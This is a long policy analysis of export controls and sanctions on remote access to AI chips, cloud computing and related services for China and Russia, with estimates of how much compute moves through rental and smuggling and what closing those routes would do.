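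The January 2026 policy on sales of the H200 and similar chips to China makes the buyer responsible for checking who uses the chips. The exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures to BIS and list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The buyer must keep out military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List.

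Under the policy, if the buyer rents out the chips, it and its customers also need BIS's approval to share the parameters of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application. Chinese AI companies often publish their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require them to get BIS's approval before publishing a model trained on these chips.

Neither the company doing the screening nor the Bureau of Industry and Security seems able to enforce this. The company is Chinese, and Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so it could not easily turn away an intelligence service. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but its officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China. It also expected 100 more applications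 a year and 28.3 more hours of work on them, or about 17 minutes each, which is too little time to investigate a data centre's remote users.

### Customers with several providers

A company can rent from several unrelated providers, often for good reasons such as price or protection against failures, and each provider will see only its own part of the company's business. Section 744.24 combines linked data centres but not separate ones that merely share a customer.

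Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones. The usual remedy is to make banks report to a central office, which can combine their reports. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme like this for computing, in which providers would check customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power and report suspicious ones to the government.

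Shared reporting would work only if providers reported customers well below the licensing threshold, because those are the customers whose totals are unknown. Providers would also need to use the same identifier for each company, such as a registration number, and name its ultimate parent. The central office could then add up the TPP. Providers could instead compare encrypted customer identifiers, which would reveal matches without revealing their full customer lists, but somebody would still have to investigate each match.

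BIS has no direct authority over most foreign providers, though it could make reporting a condition of their chip licences. A provider that uses only Chinese chips would not need a licence, so it would not report. The central office would also be no better than its members at recognising a customer's hidden parent company. Shared reporting would mostly catch customers who use their own names with every provider. These probably include many large commercial customers.

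### Privacy, trade secrets and small providers

A list of who rents how many chips is commercially valuable because it can reveal that a company is about to train a new model, roughly how large the model will be and when the training should end. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also develop their own AI, so their customers have reason to worry about what these companies record. Privacy law may also stop a provider from giving a foreign government information about individuals. BIS allowed for this when it asked approved data centres for their customer lists.

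Some checks are much more intrusive than others. A provider needs company names, parent companies and chip counts for its contracts and bills. Power readings reveal more, but not the customer's data. Inspecting programs or training text would expose trade secrets and private messages, and some customers pay for encryption that keeps even the provider out. A regulator can get most of the benefit from the contract and billing information, and reserve closer monitoring for customers who want to use the recommender exception.

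Compliance is harder for small providers to afford. A provider that rents out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, with 70 percent use, earns about $12 million a year. If a compliance officer and outside lawyers cost $300,000, that is 2.4 percent of its revenue. A provider with 100,000 chips could spend ten times as much and use only 0.24 percent of its revenue. The threshold gives the smallest providers some relief, because one with only 700 H100s cannot exceed it, whoever its customers are.

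That relief may not last if suppliers are more cautious than the law requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that sellers have refused to supply neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, if any of their capacity goes to Chinese companies. The rule allows such rentals below a TPP of 12 million, but a seller can check a promise to have no Chinese customers more easily than a promise to keep them under that threshold, and a mistake could harm it far more than a lost sale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) likewise describes suppliers and investors pulling back from business connected with China.

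The burden of uncertainty therefore falls partly on customers whom BIS decided not to restrict. Clearer instructions on what counts as a sufficient enquiry would reduce this burden. A database of companies whose headquarters location BIS has already determined would also help, because hundreds of providers would not each have to investigate the same customers.

### Repair firms and software vendors

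Controls on servicing or software support would raise the same questions for companies that have much less information.

| Fact | Cloud provider | Visiting repair engineer | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, payment and login records | Company that ordered the repair | Buyer of the licence, but often nobody for a free download |
| Ultimate parent | Company documents, on request | Company documents, on request | Company documents, on request |
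| Computing power | Metered all the time | Racks in the room | Number of licences, if the vendor charges per chip |
| Kind of work | Patterns of power and traffic | Almost nothing | Error and usage reports, if the customer allows them |
| Later changes | Visible during the contract | Visible at the next visit | Visible at renewal, if there is one |

Repair staff who receive a broken board by post know even less than a visiting engineer, because they cannot tell whether the board came from a machine with 80 chips or 8,000. Software vendors know similarly little when a customer installs their programs on a network with no outside connection. Firmware that reports a chip's location would not show the vendor who is using the chip.

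A cloud provider can cut off a forbidden customer faster than a repair firm or a software vendor can. A repair firm can only refuse the next job, and a software vendor whose license keys don't expire can only withhold the next update.

A control on repairs that depended on the machine's use would therefore be nearly unworkable, except where the owner is a known weapons laboratory. Repair firms can reasonably find out the customer's name, the machine's location and, on site, its approximate size. They would need only facts like these to comply with a list of forbidden owners or a ban on servicing any large machine in a particular country. But such a ban would also stop repairs to harmless machines, and a list would miss owners the government had not yet identified.

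## Services bans already in force against Russia

The European Union bans its companies and citizens from repairing, advising on or financing advanced computers in Russia, whatever the owners use them for. Since November 2025 it has also banned them from renting supercomputing time to Russian organisations. The United States has a narrower ban on IT services for Russia. Both are sanctions, which can restrict a service directly, whereas US export law can restrict a service only through its connection to an item.

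### How EU law ties services to goods

The main text is *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, which EU governments agreed in July 2014 and have amended many times since. In most of its bans on advanced goods, the first paragraph forbids anyone to sell, supply, transfer or export the listed goods to Russia or for use there, "whether or not originating in the Union". The second forbids technical assistance, brokering and other services related to those goods and to their "provision, manufacture, maintenance and use", as well as financing for any of this. Later amendments extended the bans to intellectual property licences.

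The regulation defines technical assistance as support with repairs, development, manufacture, assembly, testing, maintenance "or any other technical service", including spoken advice. Brokering means arranging a deal between other parties. A parallel regulation on the occupied parts of Ukraine defines brokering to include arranging sales "from a third country to any other third country". A Dutch agent therefore cannot arrange for a Turkish company to sell chips to Moscow, even if the chips never enter the EU.

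The lists of goods include computers far smaller than a supercomputer, so a single server with eight H100s falls under the ban. For an EU company that deals with a Russian research institute, the pattern works roughly as follows:

| What the company does | Which part of the pattern applies |
|---|---|
| Sells or leases the institute a server | Ban on supplying the goods |
| Replaces a board in the institute's Chinese-made server | Technical assistance |
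| Explains by telephone how to adjust the network | Technical assistance |
| Finds a foreign seller of spare chips | Brokering |
| Lends money to buy the chips | Financing |
| Rents the institute time on a machine in Finland | Doubtful, because the machine stays in Finland |

The second row shows the biggest difference from US export law, which generally lets an American engineer repair a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese parts. A European engineer cannot do the same in Russia, because the EU ban depends on the type of machine, not on where its parts came from. The financing clause also covers ordinary bank loans, which the US outbound investment rule excludes.

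The regulation binds EU companies, anyone inside the EU and EU citizens anywhere in the world. For the bans on professional services, Mondaq's *European Commission updates its FAQs on provision of services* notes that citizens must comply even as employees of a company that serves its own Russian subsidiary. The exception is for citizens who have lived in Russia since before February 24, 2022. The regulation therefore bars a German engineer at a maintenance company in Singapore, but not a Singaporean colleague, from servicing a Russian supercomputer.

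### The computing services ban of October 2025

This pattern did not clearly cover renting time on a machine in Finland, and the EU dealt with that separately in Article 5n of the same regulation. Article 5n bans certain services whether or not they involve listed goods. According to the European Commission (2026), the ban began in June 2022 with accounting, tax advice, management consulting and public relations. That October, the EU added IT consultancy, which includes helping customers install computers and networks.

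The EU's 19th sanctions package, adopted on October 23, 2025, extended Article 5n to AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing. The extension was meant to block Russian access to "advanced digital capabilities within the Union", according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025).

The Council of the EU's *Verordnung (EU) 2025/2033 des Rates* (2025), the German version of the amending regulation, defines the banned AI services as access to models, or to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them. (It has *Interferenz*, "interference", where it should have "inference", which means running a finished model.) The ban on high-performance computing includes access to computing accelerated by graphics processors. Neither definition sets a minimum size, so the ban covers a Russian company that rents one graphics processor in Paris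 for an hour, whereas section 744.24 of the US rules starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

Squire Patton Boggs' *EU sanctions update* describes the Commission's January 2026 guidance on the new terms as a substantial expansion and clarification. According to Baker McKenzie's *EU issues new FAQ guidance on Nord Stream transaction ban*, the guidance separates access to hosted AI models from access to platforms for training and running models, and divides the computing power covered into two main categories. The EU has since adopted further sanctions, and those of November 2026 mainly concern banks, energy and disinformation networks, judging by the summary in EEAS's *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*.

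**Customers.** The ban covers services to the Russian government and to companies and other organisations established in Russia. It does not mention private individuals, so a student in Moscow who rents a server in her own name seems to fall outside it. A Russian-owned company in Dubai is not established in Russia, but the ban also covers indirect services, so a provider would break the ban if it knew the Dubai company was passing the computing time to its parent. The US headquarters test would cover the Dubai company whether or not it passed the computing time on.

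The sanctions on Belarus are narrower than those on Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts 19th Package Against Russia and Parallel Sanctions On Belarus* (2025), they ban services only to the Belarusian state and its public bodies, corporations and agencies. A private company in Minsk can still rent a cluster in the EU, and a Russian customer could try to rent one through such a company.

Article 5n also bans technical assistance, brokering and finance related to the services it lists. The October package widened this ban. According to Mayer Brown, related help previously counted only if it was connected with providing the banned service, and the package removed that condition. For example, a Russian company might rent chips from a provider in Kazakhstan and hire a Czech programmer to make its training program run faster on them. The programmer now probably breaks the ban, even without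 helping the provider deliver its service.

Any other service to the Russian government needs prior authorisation from a national authority. Even a printer repair requires permission, so it matters much less whether a ministry's computer is listed.

The ban on AI and computing services began on November 25, 2025, about a month after the regulation took effect. Providers of computing services had no extra time to finish existing contracts, while providers of tourism services had until January 1, 2026.

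National authorities can permit computing services for humanitarian work, civil nuclear safety, some telecommunications, and the operation of systems essential to health or safety. They can also permit services exclusively for Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU or certain partner countries. Article 5n lets companies supply some engineering and satellite services without a permit in a public health emergency or natural disaster, but not computing services. If a Russian flood-forecasting centre urgently needed extra computing power, its provider would first have to get a permit.

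A separate exception covers open-source software. According to *EU Adopts 19th Russia Sanctions Package Alongside New Sanctions* (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, 2025), authorities may permit AI and computing services where Russian citizens strictly need them for international open-source projects. The paper describes this as the only ground for a permit, which is slightly overstated because the general grounds above also apply. The exception would matter most for a programmer at a Russian institute who has to test changes to shared code on European servers.

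### The US determination of June 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14071 of April 2022 lets the Treasury Secretary ban "any category of services" to people in Russia. In September 2022 Treasury used it to ban quantum computing services, three years before the EU did.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued the next computing ban on June 12, 2024, and it took effect on September 12, 2024. The ban, set out in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), covers all IT consultancy and design services. It covers IT support and cloud services only for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* (2024) gives accounting-style planning systems, customer databases and supply-chain programs as examples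 of business management software.

Orrick describes IT consultancy as technical expertise that solves a client's problems with software, hardware or a whole computer system. By that description, an American who diagnoses a fault in a Russian supercomputer over the telephone would break the ban without sending any item. The cloud ban covers only services connected with the listed programs, so it does not stop a Russian company from renting 100 H100s and installing its own software. Other US sanctions may still forbid the deal, particularly if the customer is on a sanctions list.

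The main exclusions are for Russian companies that Americans own or control, for foreign owners who are closing or selling a Russian business, and for certain software. According to JD Supra, the software exclusion covers services for any software that a supplier may send to Russia without a licence, so the sanctions depend partly on export law. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that BIS introduced licence requirements for the same business and design programs at the same time. Without those requirements, the exclusion could have exempted many of the services the ban was meant to stop.

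The table compares these two bans with the US rule of November 2026. Russia, like China, is in Country Group D:5, so all three measures can affect Russian customers.

| | EU, Article 5n | US determination of 2024 | US section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The service | The service | Supply of chips to data centres abroad |
| Customers | Russian state and organisations established in Russia | Anyone located in Russia | Companies with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
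| Rented computing power | Any amount | Only for listed business and design software | Above a total processing performance of 12 million |
| Who must comply | EU companies and citizens, and anyone in the EU | Americans, and anyone in the United States | Anyone who supplies or transfers the chips abroad |
| Data centres in the regulator's own territory | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

### What the bans have done

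Most of the large American providers reduced their Russian business long before these bans required it. In March 2022 Amazon and Google stopped accepting new cloud customers in Russia, and Microsoft suspended new sales there. Kommersant reported that month that Russian officials expected data storage to run short within about two months, but no shortage on the scale they feared followed. Domestic providers such as Yandex, VK and Cloud.ru (which grew out of the state-controlled bank Sber) took over much of the demand, and the research firm iKS-Consulting estimated that the Russian market for cloud infrastructure grew by about a third in 2023.

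These departures cannot count as an effect of the later bans, because companies left over public pressure, payment problems, existing sanctions and fear of more. Two later episodes are better evidence of the bans' effect. In March 2024, as a transition period for an EU ban on business software ended, the Russian reseller Softline reported that Microsoft would cut off Russian companies from dozens of cloud products. Notion, an American maker of note-taking and project-planning software, cited the American restrictions when it closed its Russian customers' accounts on September 9, 2024, three days before the US determination took effect.

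Notion's response was broader than one might expect for a measure aimed at Russia's defence industry. For a provider with many small customers, closing every account in a country is cheaper than finding out which ones the law still allows. Closing them all makes a services ban more effective against customers who sign up under their own names, but it also cuts off people the government did not particularly want to restrict.

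Customers who had installed programs on their own machines were better placed to keep using them. Many large Russian companies kept using software from the German company SAP after it left Russia, though without official updates, while others moved to products from the Russian company 1C. Some customers replaced services with hardware. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months.

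**Aircraft servicing.** The ban on servicing aircraft is older than the computing ban, and there are better figures on its effects. In February 2022 the EU forbade its companies to supply parts for Russian aircraft or maintain them, and American restrictions had a similar effect on Boeing. Russian airlines took parts from some planes to repair others, and Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for repairs in 2023. Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, mostly through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024.

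The ban therefore raised costs and may have made flying less safe, but it did not ground the fleet. A similar ban would probably affect supercomputers even less, because one missing part can ground an aircraft but not stop a supercomputer. Computer parts are also easier to smuggle than landing gear and don't need airworthiness certification.

EU countries must tell each other and the Commission about each authorisation under Article 5n within two weeks, but the regulation does not require them to publish how many they grant. The number of applications would also be an incomplete measure of the services supplied. According to VATupdate (2024), one authorisation can cover a series of similar services to the same Russian customer, and Germany has issued a general approval for services under Article 5n, which spares companies from applying case by case. A low count could therefore mean that few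 companies still serve Russia or that many use general approvals.

National courts enforce EU sanctions. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. The case shows that European courts will punish the transfer of knowledge as well as goods. However, it involved stolen documents, and passing on documents is easier to prove than providing an hour of advice or computing time.

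Microsoft agreed in April 2023 to pay OFAC, the US sanctions office, about $3 million over software and related services sold to customers in Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria and to sanctioned Russian organisations. The sales dated from 2012 to 2019, so they came under older sanctions. Microsoft had often sold through resellers without learning who the final customer was, and its screening missed some names written in Cyrillic, problems that a ban on computing services would also face.

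The evidence is weakest on how much computing power Russian users have lost, which is the question that matters most for supercomputers. The EU's ban is only a year old, and American providers had stopped accepting new Russian customers more than three years before it began. Even a complete list of closed accounts would not show whether the customers gave up their work or moved it to Yandex.

### What carries over to China

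The EU could easily reuse the wording of its Russia sanctions for China. The existing terms would cover servicing, software support, leasing and finance for Chinese supercomputers, and a clause like the one in Article 5n would cover remote use. It would be harder to get all 27 governments to agree, as EU sanctions require, because many have far more trade to lose with China than they had with Russia. The EU's ordinary export rules, which already apply to China, control technical assistance mainly when it may help with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

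An American president could act more quickly. Executive Order 14071 rests on emergency economic powers that are not limited to Russia, and the president used them in 2023 to restrict investment in Chinese technology. A similar order could forbid Americans to rent large clusters to Chinese companies or repair their supercomputers, even though export law does not clearly cover remote access. It would cover data centres in Texas but not a Japanese operator, so it would complement section 744.24. However, the president would have to declare or extend a national emergency, and a successor could revoke the order.

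Russia is a poor guide to how well such a ban would work against China. When the war began, the fastest Russian machine in the TOP500 ranking was Yandex's Chervonenkis, which reached 21.5 petaflops on American chips. China's LineShine is about a hundred times as fast. Russian processor designers depended on factories in Taiwan, which stopped serving them in 2022, while China has SMIC to make chips and Huawei to design them. A Chinese company that lost its foreign cloud provider or repair contractor would have many more domestic ones to choose from than a Russian company would.

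Nearly 40 governments joined the export controls on Russia, including all the main producers of advanced chips and chipmaking tools outside China. In 2023, the United States spent months persuading just Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, and the Dutch government is now lobbying against a ban on servicing them. If only American companies had to stop providing services to China, engineers and data centres in other rich countries could take over much of the work. China can also retaliate more effectively than Russia, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and a 2021 law allows it to punish companies that carry out foreign sanctions against it.

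Russia, however, could turn to China for replacement hardware and to intermediaries there for Western parts, while China has no larger industrial power to turn to. If the United States and its allies did agree on a ban, Chinese customers would have to rely on their own industry and on smuggling. For the newest systems, where Chinese suppliers are weakest, a ban could harm those customers more than the bans on Russia harmed Russian users of ordinary business software.

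Anyone adapting the EU's wording for China would also have to decide whether to set a minimum size. A ban without one makes sense against a country with which the EU wants to end most trade. In China, it would cover thousands of app developers, shops and university groups that rent a few chips at a time, and providers would probably treat them as Notion treated its Russian customers.

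## How much computing power moves by these routes, and what closing them does

When a Chinese company loses a foreign cloud provider, the effect depends on how much computing power it was renting and how easily it can find more. Both are hard to measure, because chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre do not appear in Chinese trade statistics and sales of smuggled chips go unreported.

### Rented chips

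BIS gave no figure for the computing power at issue when it announced the November 2026 rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). It had been studying the market since at least August, when Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) described an official effort to map how Chinese AI companies legally rented chips overseas.

The main public estimates come from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research organisation that set out six routes to AI computing power for China in December 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports the centre's finding that about 13 percent of the computing power China gets through remote access comes from data centres in the United States and the rest from other countries. The November rule does not cover the American data centres. ByteDance,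 the Chinese company that created TikTok, probably accounts for most of the American share. The centre estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers, but the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000.

These figures imply a rough total for China's remote access. If ByteDance accounted for the whole American share, the total would be:

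60,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 460,000 Blackwell chips

If ByteDance accounted for just over half of the American share, the total would be nearly twice as large, about 920,000. Both numbers depend on the central estimate for ByteDance, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By that measure, a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, and China has remote access to between 1.2 and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the measure leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

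Another calculation, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts instead with estimated sales of American AI chips, about 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds leaves 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves about 11 million at cloud providers. This is the most that all customers together could rent, so it cannot show how much Chinese customers use, but a Chinese share of a tenth to a fifth is at least possible.

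The research firm SemiAnalysis seems to think the American share is bigger. According to Rogelberg, it expects Chinese spending on computing in US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including the building, 60,000 Blackwells would cost $3 billion and 200,000 would cost $10 billion. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless SemiAnalysis is counting contracts that run for several years, or data centres that Chinese subsidiaries build for themselves.

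SemiAnalysis also forecasts that the large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. Some of the rented chips may have little to do with developing AI models. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business, which needs computers in the United States to serve its users.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the better-studied route because it leaves court records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the likely total at 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore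 make up about a third of China's computing power at the median estimate, but the share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing for the same electricity. Their evidence includes public trade data. China records imports by where they were made and Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in Chinese statistics as an import from Taiwan but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China.

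The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server, and prices jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more for the year. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. The inference from prices is reasonable, but some of the servers could contain H200s, which the United States began to license for China in January 2026.

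C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than a five-hundredth of SemiAnalysis's figure for one year. This is the best supported of the three figures but the least useful as an estimate of the total, because C4ADS used a six-month window of records and counted only chips that the documents named. It says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

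### Activities nobody has counted

| Activity | Best available figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from US data centres | ByteDance: 60,000 Blackwells (10,000–200,000) | Estimate for the end of 2026 |
| Renting from other countries | About 87 percent of remote access | Estimate |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) | Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 |
| Repair in China | 500 and 200 chips a month at two workshops | The workshops' own statements |
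| Servicing by foreign engineers | None | |
| Drivers, firmware and advice | None | |
| Ordinary loans | None | |

There are no comparable figures for repair and software support, partly because neither has an obvious unit of measurement. An engineer who fixes a network switch may bring 1,000 idle chips back into use or may save the owner an hour. A driver update adds no chips but can make all the existing ones faster. One could estimate the effect of repairs from failure rates, such as the 9 percent a year in Meta's cluster, but not how much of the repair work foreigners do. Suppliers know how many service contracts and licence keys they have sold in China, so a government that wanted to restrict these activities could start by asking them for those numbers.

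### The licence requirement for five countries

The November rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with no computing threshold. A supplier needs a licence to sell even one server with these chips to a Malaysian university, and a Thai company needs one to resell such a server to another Thai company. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

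According to Stan, the exemption for companies based in the United States or with an American parent depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering both the final recipient and the end user, so a Malaysian landlord that houses an American company's servers may benefit too. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for BIS. They still cannot serve Chinese customers freely, because section 744.24 applies to large deployments wherever the provider is headquartered.

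BIS chose the five countries for their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule contains no evidence for individual countries and no estimate of how much diversion BIS could have stopped by enforcing its existing rules. The case is easiest to make for Malaysia and Indonesia, given the trade data, and for Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. It is harder to make for Brazil, which does not appear in the shipments C4ADS reports or in SemiAnalysis's account of the trade through Southeast Asia.

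Suppliers reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the old policy of allowing remote access before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He is right that BIS had long allowed it openly. Representative Bill Huizenga used the same comparison to argue for restricting it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed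 the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The Southeast Asian governments had been trying to avoid a rule like this. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, shortly after reports that Washington was planning restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Both Singapore and Malaysia were listed anyway, so other governments have less reason to think that cooperation will spare them. The five can still argue their case in the public comments.

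China could respond as it did in May 2025, when BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break US law and China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped to enforce the warning could be breaking Chinese law. The ministry could say the same to a Singapore operator that turns away Chinese customers, and the operator would have reason to take the threat seriously if it also did business in China. BIS released the November rule days before President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so the two governments could also bargain over the rule.

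### Whether Chinese developers lose computing power

Chinese customers have so far lost some computing power, or at least have had to wait for it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators or customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting a Blackwell chip for three years costs about $79,000, so the total corresponds to roughly 160,000 chips. Some of this business probably had nothing to do with China, since the five-country requirement also holds up chips for local customers. Delayed contracts may resume if BIS grants licences. The grace period for operators with existing Chinese customers runs until February, so most of the effect on running clusters has yet to come.

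China had around 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding an estimated 1.2 million for remote access gives a total of 3.1 million, of which a little over a million is in data centres outside China and the United States. If BIS refused every licence, Chinese developers would lose about a third of their computing power. That is close to an upper limit for this estimate of remote access, because BIS has promised case-by-case review and exempted recommender systems, and the number of chips inside China has grown since 2025.

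The most careful forecast, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms in two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal that sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies. In the other, the US government enforces controls on remote access and smuggling, and stops licensing H200 sales to China.

| | Deal with China | Strict enforcement |
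|---|---|---|
| US lead in 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Assuming the American total is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 70 percent less computing power in 2030 if their chipmakers struggle, and 40 percent less if they do well. Rhodium tests several measures together, so the remote-access rule alone would have a smaller effect.

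The best evidence on the other side comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. It argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips at the time, even though it has far fewer chips overall. A country with a third less computing power could still match those runs by cutting back on other uses, such as experiments or service to customers. CSIS expects this to become harder, because by 2030 a single leading model may need millions of chips.

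Chinese models could therefore stay near the frontier for some time after the supply of chips falls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible lag of up to nine months. This is also a forecast, and it reflects both export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may also adapt by training models at home and running the finished ones abroad. The rule's threshold does little to restrict the use of finished models. This arrangement would not replace the lost computing power, but it would reduce the harm from losing it.

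### Smuggling and moves to other countries

The overseas rental market exists partly because Chinese companies could not buy the best chips and rented them instead. The deal in Indonesia between Indosat and INF Tech, for example, made sense mainly because INF Tech could not have received the servers without a licence. This is good evidence that closing one route shifts some demand to another, but weaker evidence of how much, since many Chinese companies also rent abroad to serve customers there.

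What will happen after November 2026 is uncertain. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, expects smugglers to shift from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Some smugglers already had other routes before the rule. C4ADS had found shipments passing through India, which is not among the five countries.

The rule could even help smugglers in the short term. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A buyer in the same country now usually needs a licence, which takes time, while a smuggler can pay at once. Operators with unpaid loans and idle servers will be tempted to sell to smugglers. BIS could reduce that temptation by quickly approving sales to reputable buyers.

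Smugglers cannot easily replace a large rental contract, though. A customer that loses access to 10,000 rented Blackwells in Malaysia needs about 140 racks, liquid cooling, and technicians who can keep the system running without Nvidia's help to replace them. The remote-access rule cannot be the only cause of smuggling, because the suspicious trade had surged earlier in 2026, when renting abroad was still mostly legal.

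The easiest legal move for Chinese companies is to data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover. Few have made it. According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, they probably prefer third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. The November rule makes them choose between that risk and having less computing power. If the American share of China's remote access rises well above 13 percent in 2027, much of the demand will have moved rather than disappeared. That might still improve American security, since the provider would be within reach of US courts.

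### Chinese chips and clouds

Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and give up a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Large customers have been looking for alternatives. ByteDance wants its own AI chip ready within months, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, and Qualcomm, an American chip designer, is helping it secure factory capacity. Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, quotes analysts who expect ByteDance's spending to benefit smaller Chinese suppliers such as Iluvatar CoreX. A customer of that size can pay for the software work that makes an unfamiliar chip usable, which then benefits other buyers.

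Both reports appeared in the summer of 2026, months before the remote-access rule, so the rule cannot have caused what they describe. Earlier controls on sales are a more plausible cause. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that American controls reinforced Beijing's belief that depending on foreign technology was a security risk.

But Beijing would be pushing domestic chips anyway. It published its national AI strategy in 2017, five years before the main chip controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese chip factories were told to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers, and that officials told AI developers to run finished models on Chinese chips. Beijing was also slow to approve H200 imports after Washington had agreed to the sales, so legal access to rented American chips in Malaysia is not going to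 make it abandon Huawei.

Production also limits how quickly Chinese chipmakers can benefit from extra demand. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each counts as 0.8 of an H100, that is 160,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling. If Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make, customers returning from abroad will raise prices before they raise output. Higher prices eventually pay for new factories, but those factories need the chipmaking tools that other controls restrict.

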